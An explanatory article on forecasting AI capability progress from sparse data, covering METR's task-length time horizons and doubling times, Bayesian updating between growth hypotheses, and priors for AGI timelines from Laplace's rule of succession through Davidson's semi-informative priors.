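# Forecasting AI capability progress from sparse data

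## What there is to forecast from

Forecasting AI capability progress means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Companies and governments already plan around such estimates. The evidence behind them is thin. It consists of a few series of test scores, most only several years long, on a technology with no close precedent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, concludes that the methods are immature and that the field lacks the forecasts with known outcomes needed to calibrate them.

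### Two kinds of forecast

Some forecasts predict when a one-time event will happen. The event most people ask about is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Other forecasts predict a measured score at a given date, such as the best available model's score on a particular test at the end of 2027.

Forecasters can get feedback on a predicted score within months, and again with each new model, but they can check a predicted date for AGI only once. Until AGI arrives or 2035 passes, no result can show whether a forecast of 2035 was better than one of 2060.

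Event forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who cite both figures, add that framing the question differently under the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* reads only "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone will grade it a year later.

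Forecasters often try to predict when an event will happen by choosing a threshold for a score and extrapolating to when the score will cross it. Even a sound extrapolation can produce a badly wrong forecast if the threshold turns out not to mark the event. In recent years, forecasters have very often used the time horizon as the score.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time.

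To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do a set of tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how its success rate falls as the professionals' times increase, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Time horizons are easy to misread, and METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains at length what they do not mean. A two-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on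 about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon compares models with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, on self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, using more tasks and new testing software. Five of the values it published then show the growth:

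| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | METR's confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time is how long a quantity like this takes to double. Going from 3.5 to 320 minutes took about six and a half doublings over 32 months, or about five months per doubling on average. A line that METR fitted to its estimates since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. Both are fair summaries of the same period, and the gap between them suggests how much the result depends on the method.

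METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some capabilities, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

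### Sparse and novel

A trend at the frontier depends on the models that set a record when they came out. METR's original series had 17 of them. The January revision had 11, and METR added three older models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) from the earlier series, so the curve from 2019 to late 2025 has 14 points, about two a year.

Any claim about a recent change in the trend rests on fewer data points than the longer trend does. METR suggested in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, notes that only six data points drove that estimate. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days but did not give an interval for it, although it gave intervals for the longer periods.

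Even these 14 points are somewhat weaker evidence than 14 independent points would be, because METR runs the models on largely the same tasks with the same human times. An error in the human time for one long task affects the results of every model that attempts it.

AGI has never been built, so forecasters have no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. They can count only the years, or the amount of research effort, that have gone by without it.

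More data would not remove another difficulty, which is that the event being forecast has never happened before and the process that produced the trend may not repeat. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. AI systems that speed up AI research would have the opposite effect. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically.

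### Beliefs as numbers

Since there is no frequency to look up, a probability in this field is a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 is as confident that it will as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red.

Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change such a belief. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after considering the evidence. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the same products for all the rival hypotheses, including this one.

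A hypothetical forecaster in early 2025 knows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. She considers two hypotheses. In the slow one, horizons double every seven months, which was METR's estimate at the time, and in the fast one they double every four months. She assigns a probability of 70% to the slow hypothesis and 30% to the fast one. Claude Opus 4.5 comes out nine months later. Under the slow hypothesis, she expects its horizon to be 60 × 2^(9/7), or about 146 minutes, and under the fast one 60 × 2^(9/4), or about 285 minutes. METR measures its horizon at 320 minutes.

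How strongly that favours the fast hypothesis depends on how much single results scatter. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that they scatter around the expected value by a factor of 1.6 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A result between 250 and 400 minutes then has a probability of 37% if doubling is fast and 11% if it is slow. So:

posterior for fast = (0.30 × 0.37) / (0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70 × 0.11) = 0.111 / 0.188 ≈ 59%

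By the same arithmetic, a colleague who started at 10% for fast doubling would end up at 27%. Both forecasters would have updated correctly on the same result, but one would still be more than twice as confident as the other. Three independent results of this strength would bring them to 94% and 81%, and their disagreement would then hardly matter. But there are only two record-setting models a year, and they aren't independent, so forecasters may wait a long time for that much evidence. Much of the argument about AI timelines is therefore about priors.

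In practice a forecaster spreads her belief over many possible doubling times, and reports a credible interval: a range that holds the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model and the prior. Say that in January 2026 she is 80% sure that the doubling time lies between four and seven months. Five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 lead to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Her 80% credible interval for reaching that level therefore runs from July 2027 to October 2028. (The ranges in METR's table are confidence intervals. METR gets them by redrawing its tasks and runs at random and estimating again, and no prior goes into them.)

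### Where the error comes from

The fifteen-month interval accounts only for uncertainty in the doubling time. It is right only if 320 minutes is the correct starting point, growth is exponential, and the conditions behind that growth stay the same. A forecast of AI progress can be wrong about any of these four things.

When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.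 The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An accurate score can also measure something other than what the forecaster cares about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of real tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times higher. An expert inside a company may need only a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders need for the same task, which would explain part of the gap but not all of it.

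Even if growth is exactly exponential, a short series leaves its rate uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. The difference compounds, so after three years a forecast using the shorter doubling time is about eleven times one using the longer.

Growth may follow an exponential, something faster, or an S-shaped curve that flattens out. An interval around a doubling time doesn't include this uncertainty, called model-form uncertainty, because it is calculated by assuming exponential growth. METR found that an exponential fitted its 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It has seen no sign of the slowing that an S-curve requires. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the absence of slowing so far is only weak evidence about whether growth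 will eventually flatten out.

*Change in the process.* A structural break is a change after which the old data no longer describe the process, however well a curve fitted them. One may have happened this autumn. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that it was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

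Either something happened that their model gave a very low probability, or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

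As of late November 2026, dated forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century. Lifland and colleagues now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will likely bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the best humans working without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee notes that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in the spring, gave a median of 2050 under a definition that requires AI to beat top professionals at non-physical work.

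## Indifference and Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster needs a prior even if she knows only that nobody has built AGI yet. One old proposal is that she give possibilities equal probability if she has no reason to think one more likely than another. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. He stated the principle and immediately warned that it can lead to contradictions, as the philosopher John Norton recounts in *Problems for Probability*.

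The principle of indifference seems uncontroversial for a die, where it gives each face a probability of one sixth. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace went further and applied it to an unknown chance, which let him calculate the probability of the next outcome from only the record of past outcomes.

### Deriving the rule

In his best-known example, Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p that the sun rises. He started with a uniform prior, taking every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally probable before counting any sunrises.

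If s of n trials have succeeded, the likelihood of a given p is proportional to p^s (1−p)^(n−s). The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p, weighted by that likelihood:

chance of success next = ∫ p^(s+1) (1−p)^(n−s) dp / ∫ p^s (1−p)^(n−s) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The top one equals (s+1)!(n−s)!/(n+2)! and the bottom one s!(n−s)!/(n+1)!, so nearly everything cancels and leaves

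chance of success next = (s+1)/(n+2)

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule without calculus. A ball rolls along a table and stops at a random point, which represents the success probability p. Then n more balls roll the same way, and s of them stop to the left of the first. The n+1 balls divide the table into n+2 gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Since s+1 of these gaps are to the left of the first ball, the next ball stops to its left with probability (s+1)/(n+2), which is the rule of succession.

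The formula treats the forecaster as if she had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Forecasters call these virtual observations. They keep the estimate away from certainty when there is little evidence. For example, after three sunrises in three days, the formula gives a 4/5 chance of a sunrise the next day.

Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Critics have mocked the figure ever since, but it was based only on how many times the sun had risen. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. A forecaster who applies the rule to AGI likewise sets aside everything she knows about AI except how long people have tried to build it.

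For an event that has never happened, s is zero and the chance for the next trial is 1/(n+2). To get the chance of m further failures, she multiplies the chances of failing each time and lets each failure lower the estimate for the next trial:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is whatever remains:

chance of at least one success = m/(n+m+1)

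### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. His definition also requires that AGI cost no more than a human doing the same work. He started counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, which gave 64 years without AGI by 2020. With n = 64 and m = 16, the rule gives a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 20%.

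Davidson presented this figure to criticise it. Before any failures have been observed, the same rule gives AI research a 1/2 chance of succeeding in its first year and a 10/11 (91%) chance of succeeding within its first ten. Hardly anyone would find those odds plausible for an ambitious research project.

The choice of a year as the trial is also arbitrary. The formula gives these results for other choices:

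| One trial | AGI in the first year | AGI in the first ten years | AGI by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | – | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 50% | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 92% | 99.2% | 20.0% |
| One day | 99.7% | 99.97% | 20.0% |

The last column barely changes with trial length. Once n is large, the 1 in n+m+1 hardly matters, and the answer depends on the ratio of future trials to past ones, which is the same in years (16 to 64) as in days (5,844 to 23,376). Trial length matters most before there is any evidence, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length, and a year holds 365 daily trials. After 64 years of failure, almost all of that difference is gone.

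Davidson's estimates still depend on when the count begins. In his sensitivity tests, starting the count in 1800, with the industrial revolution, gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000, around when he estimates that computation matching the human brain's first became affordable, gives 43%.

The rule also uses very little information. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, n rises to 70, and the chance for the following year is 1 in 72, down from 1 in 66 in 2020. Those six years enter the calculation only as six more failures, even though they include the whole rise in METR's time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

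### A version without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, try to remove the rule's dependence on an arbitrary choice of trial length. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to estimate the probability of another decade without one. One counts a single ten-year trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their estimates differ because they started with different priors. Before seeing the data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

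The gap is wider than in the AGI table because there have been so few trials. Dividing the decade into shorter and shorter periods brings the answer down towards 1/2.

Sevilla and Erdil replace trials with a continuous process in which events arrive at an unknown average rate λ per unit of time. They want a prior for λ that doesn't depend on whether the forecaster measures time in days or years, and the density that meets this condition is proportional to 1/λ. After S events in a period T, it gives

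chance of no event in the next t = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

For an event that has never happened, S is zero. Anything to the power of zero is 1, so the formula would make the event impossible. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success:

chance of no event in the next t = (1 + t/T)^(−1)

Laplace's rule approaches the same expression as the length of each trial shrinks towards zero. For AGI, the expression gives 1 − 1/(1 + 16/64), or 20%. The probability reaches one half when t equals T, as in Lindy's law. The median arrival date was therefore 2084 as seen from 2020. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the median will be 2096, twelve years later.

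This removes the inconsistency between the seismologists, who now get the same answer in any unit. But the formula is still optimistic. After a single year of research, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year, and as T shrinks towards zero, it gives near certainty of success in any period, however short. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

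The choice of formula matters less when more events are on record. They also forecast large earthquakes in Chile over seven and a half years. Based on the last three earthquakes, their original formula gives a 38% chance of none, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Based on fourteen earthquakes, the original formula gives 44% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%. AGI forecasters have no events on record, so the virtual success is the only success in their calculations.

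### Rival priors for the same ignorance

The number of virtual successes an ignorant forecaster should start with is disputed. Laplace's uniform prior amounts to one virtual success and one virtual failure. The Jeffreys prior amounts to half of each, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)). The Haldane prior has none of either, with a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). Starting from *a* virtual successes and *a* virtual failures, the chance of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s*+*a*)/(*n*+2*a*).

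The uniform, Haldane and Jeffreys priors each have some claim to represent ignorance. The uniform prior spreads belief evenly over probabilities, while the Haldane prior spreads it evenly over the log odds. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* observes that nothing singles out probability as the right scale. Jeffreys designed his prior to avoid this choice by giving the same result on any scale.

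The three priors give very different probabilities for AGI. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66 under the uniform prior, 1 in 130 under the Jeffreys prior and zero under the Haldane prior. The chances of AGI by 2036 are about 20%, 11% and zero, respectively. As the trials get shorter, the chance of no AGI by 2036 approaches 0.8^a, so the forecasts differ only because a is 1 for the uniform prior, ½ for Jeffreys and 0 for Haldane.

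The Haldane prior's estimate of zero is easy to dismiss, because the prior simply reproduces the observed frequency of success and would have given every invention in history no chance the day before it was made. (Strictly, the zero is a limit, since this prior doesn't yield a valid posterior until there has been at least one success and one failure.) The Jeffreys prior's 11% is harder to fault. That prior still implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and an 82% chance within the first ten years, so a forecaster who finds Laplace's starting point absurd should find this one absurd too. But no evidence from AI favours the Jeffreys prior's half a virtual success over Laplace's whole one.

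### Which possibilities to treat alike

The disagreement comes from the problem Keynes warned about. Suppose someone knows nothing about the color of a book's cover. Red and not-red seem equally supported, so red gets a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

Applying the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities does not work for a continuous quantity, which has no finest division. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Someone who is indifferent over the length of the side gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under 1 cm. If she is instead indifferent over volume, which runs up to 8 cubic centimetres, she gives a probability of 1/8. Joseph Bertrand had already found three answers (1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) for the chance that a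 random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. He concluded that the question was badly posed.

The same thing happens with AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 is sure that AGI has a constant yearly rate of arrival between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the expected wait is between 10 and 1,000 years. If she spreads her belief evenly over the rate, she gives 51% to an expected wait of under 20 years. If she spreads it evenly over the wait, she gives the same possibility 1%. After 64 years of failure, her chance of AGI by 2036 is about 21% in the first case and 4% in the second. The long record has narrowed the disagreement to a factor of about five.

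The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the problem itself could settle which quantity to treat evenly, because whatever it leaves unspecified should make no difference to the answer. Two people who know nothing about a rate λ should therefore use the same prior, even if one counts in years and the other in days. This leads to the 1/λ density that Sevilla and Erdil start from. For the forecaster of 1956, it gives a 15% probability to a wait of under 20 years. After the 64 failures, it gives about 9% to AGI by 2036.

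Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, raises two objections. The first is that the people with different units aren't in quite the same state of knowledge, since both know that one set of numbers will be 365 times the other. The second is that when people know very little, Jaynes's method can impose more conditions than any prior could meet. In Norton's example, someone knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1. Many relabellings leave the problem unchanged, but no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that a similar puzzle about mixing wine and water had too many such conditions to have a solution.

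Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would believe "AGI by 2036" and "AGI by 2100" to the same degree, even though the later date includes the earlier. Probabilities can't express that unless AGI arriving between the two dates has probability zero. If we use the set of all possible priors to represent ignorance instead, no record of failure, however long, would narrow the range of answers, because some prior in the set would still lead to each one.

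If Norton is right, 64 years of failure don't support 20% or any other figure without an assumption about how AGI comes about. Zabell's conclusion from the history of the rule is less drastic: possibilities are equally probable when people judge them to be, and that judgement is an input to the calculation. This view seems more useful to someone who has to plan around a number. It also means that the 20% rests on an opinion, so one can ask whether anybody holds it.

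### Are the years interchangeable?

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success. Bruno de Finetti restated this assumption in a form that a forecaster can check against her own beliefs. Trials are exchangeable for her if the probability she assigns to any sequence of outcomes depends only on the number of successes, not on their order. De Finetti proved that someone who judges an endless sequence of trials exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success, with some prior over that chance. Laplace's rule also assumes that this prior is uniform.

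Exchangeability implies that, judged in advance, a breakthrough was as likely in 1957 as in 2020, even though far more people worked on AI in 2020, with far better computers. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, raises this as a major problem with using the rule for AI. The problem gets worse if the count starts earlier. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that if the count begins in antiquity, a constant chance makes AGI as likely in any ancient year as today.

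One response is to count effort instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has doubled every ten years since 1956 and keeps doing so, and that each unit of effort has the same chance of success. About two thirds of the effort between 1956 and 2036 then falls after 2020, so the time-invariant formula, applied to effort, gives a 67% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson got 71% when he used actual estimates and treated each researcher's year of work as a trial. But if each doubling of yearly effort is a trial, the example has 6.4 past trials and 1.6 future ones, and the formula gives 20% again. Switching from years to units of effort changes the ratio of future to past trials, which switching from years to days did not, and the rule gives no basis for choosing a unit.

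Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic but thinks this matters less than it seems. He compared his own framework, which generalises Laplace's rule, with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades the two models' yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two, because the number of remaining steps is unknown in the step model and could be as low as one.

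That defence is fair for someone who has no idea how much is left to do, but weaker for anyone who has looked at AI systems. Davidson lists overly high near-term predictions among his framework's weaknesses, because the systems of his day were far from AGI. By the same reasoning, a forecaster impressed by the time horizons measured since then could think the rule's figures are too low.

### The starting point returns

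The 64 years of failure make the absurd starting point irrelevant only if the forecaster considers no other hypothesis.

The uniform prior gives a probability of zero to the hypothesis that p is exactly zero, because a single point on a continuous range has no width. Under Laplace's rule, AGI is therefore certain to arrive eventually. Zabell observes that this is a strong claim to draw from a prior meant to express ignorance. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes Haldane's alternative, which avoids the claim by giving a generalisation such as "this never happens" a positive starting probability that rises as the record grows without a counterexample.

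Davidson's central estimate gives an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster adds the same 10% to Laplace's rule. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures in a row were certain. Under the uniform prior, their probability was only 1/65. Bayes' rule gives:

posterior for impossible = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/65) ≈ 88%

Her probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 2.4%. If she counts days, it falls to less than 1 in 10,000. Laplace's rule gave 23,376 failed days in a row a probability of 1 in 23,377, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 99.96%. The trial length now changes the answer by a factor of about 300, though it had seemed to stop mattering.

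Laplace's rule assigned such a high probability to early success that any hypothesis that predicts failure fits 64 years of failure far better, so this isn't really evidence that AGI is impossible. The time-invariant rule doesn't help, because it starts from near certainty of immediate success and so gives those 64 years no usable probability to put into Bayes' rule.

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* offers a partial defence. It describes someone estimating how long a building will stand who has never seen another building. A naive rule would mislead them, but using it would still be reasonable because, with so little data, every other method would go wrong too. That would excuse Laplace's rule if AI were the first hard thing anyone had tried to invent, but people have attempted many ambitious technologies, and few succeeded in their first year. Davidson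 uses that experience to replace the rule's 50% first-trial probability with a much lower one.

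## Priors set by a first-trial probability

Davidson published his report in March 2021. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has received one short message a year since then. The message tells her how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. She hears nothing about what AI systems can do, but she has a general idea of how long ambitious research takes. Davidson asks what chance she should give AGI of arriving by 2036. (He chose that year to allow a comparison with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.)

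He calls her answer a semi-informative prior. It uses more information than Laplace's rule, but far less than anyone who follows the field has.

### Four inputs

The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how quickly failures lower the chance that the next trial succeeds. The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting failures and what counts as one trial.

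As in Laplace's rule, every trial has the same unknown chance of success. She begins as if she had already watched v/f trials and seen v of them succeed, so that the share of successes is f. After n real failures she has v successes in v/f + n trials:

chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 and v to 1 gives Laplace's 1/(n+2).

To choose v, Davidson takes a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures:

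| Virtual successes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on the next trial | 1/1,100 | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/110 |

If the chance were 1 in 100 each time, 100 failures in a row would have a probability of about 37%. That is mildly surprising, so the estimate should fall, but only moderately. Davidson thinks lowering it to 1/110 is too small a change and lowering it to 1/1,100 is far too large, and he prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. A high v would suit someone who knew of many similar projects of about the same difficulty, while a very low v would suit someone who expected AGI to be either very easy or very hard.

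### The central case

Davidson's central calendar-year estimate uses f = 1/300 and v = 1, and counts years from 1956. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. In general, when v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

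When v is 1, f also fixes the median, because the chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials is exactly one half. Setting f to 1/300 therefore means giving even odds, in 1956, to AGI within 299 years. The median is easier to think about than the chance of success in 1957, and using it to choose f solves the problem of trial length. A forecaster who counts trials in months and keeps the median at 299 years needs f = 1/3,589, and she still gets 4.2%.

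The lower starting point also means that past failures do less to raise the probability that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule with yearly trials, 64 failures raised that probability from 10% to 88%. With f = 1/300, there was an 82% chance (299/363) of seeing those failures even if AGI is possible, so they are weak evidence that it is impossible. They raise the 10% only to 12%, and allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.7%.

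The start date also matters less. Counting from 2000 gives 4.8%, and counting from 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gives 2.3%. Counting from 5000 BC gives only 0.2%, but that counts an ancient year the same as a modern one. Davidson also weights years by technological progress, using French income per head as a rough measure. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as 139 modern years, and the result is 3.1%.

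That leaves f, as the table shows. The last column applies the same formula at the end of 2026, assuming nobody has built AGI by then.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, from 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
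| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

When f is high, the long record of failure limits the estimate, and raising f from 1/50 to 1/2 less than doubles it. When f is low, the record hardly matters and the estimate is almost proportional to f. Davidson applies this to the argument that AGI must be far off because AI researchers have tried for decades and failed. He reckons those failures can justify an estimate of around 5%, but a much lower one depends on having believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

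(Readers who know the report through Epoch AI's summary may remember a first-trial probability of 4%. That is the resulting chance by 2036. Putting 4% into the formula as f would give 15%.)

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson looked for f in four reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

He thinks the most relevant are technologies that experts consider feasible and that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so taking the list at face value would make f too high. After a rough correction, he gets 1/300, or a 25% chance of success within a century. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50. He would not go below 1/3,000, which would give a serious field a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a hundred years.

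Another class is technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 and that would transform society. Davidson counts about ten. If each had a high yearly chance of being built, we should expect several transformations per decade. He expects fewer than 0.5 per decade, and infers that f should be below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version of the argument.

Few developments have transformed work and society. One estimate assumes there have been two and spreads the chance of such a development over history in proportion to technological progress. This gives an upper limit of 1/130 for the first-trial probability of AGI, because AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind.

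Of the reference classes, notable mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson thinks this class tells us the least, though, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

He didn't combine these by formula. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and, if he must name one number, "~1/300, perhaps higher". He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

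His choice is cautious relative to his own evidence. It equals the estimate he labels conservative from the first class, while the optimistic reading and the conjectures both give higher values. One reason he gives is that AGI requires an unusually large number of separate abilities. That is plausible, but none of the reference classes measures how much harder this makes AGI, so much of the 4% comes from his judgement about AGI itself.

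He also admits that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. This is a weakness, because the dates that surveys give for AGI shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

### Counting research and computation

AI research has grown quickly, so a year of it now involves more work than a year in 1960 did. Treating each researcher's year of work as a trial gave a probability of 71% under Laplace's rule. Davidson rejects that definition because, if the field kept growing exponentially, a forecaster using it would be just as confident of success in the next year after a thousand years of failure as before.

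He instead counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He gets this from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years to date. The model is

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new research. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help, and a negative one means that ideas get harder to find. If φ is less than 1, as the history of research suggests, integrating gives A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). A 1% rise in R then always raises A by the same percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and it follows that each 1% rise in R does too.

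Under steady exponential growth, the number of these trials per year is constant, and faster growth means more of them. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson takes this as the pace for which his calendar-year f is right. Peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. One year of AI research therefore counts for roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the next sixteen become 40, and the chance by 2036 is

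40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499 ≈ 8%

The doubling from 4% to 8% comes entirely from the claim that AI research grows unusually fast. If 8.6% growth were normal for a research field, the estimate would be 5%.

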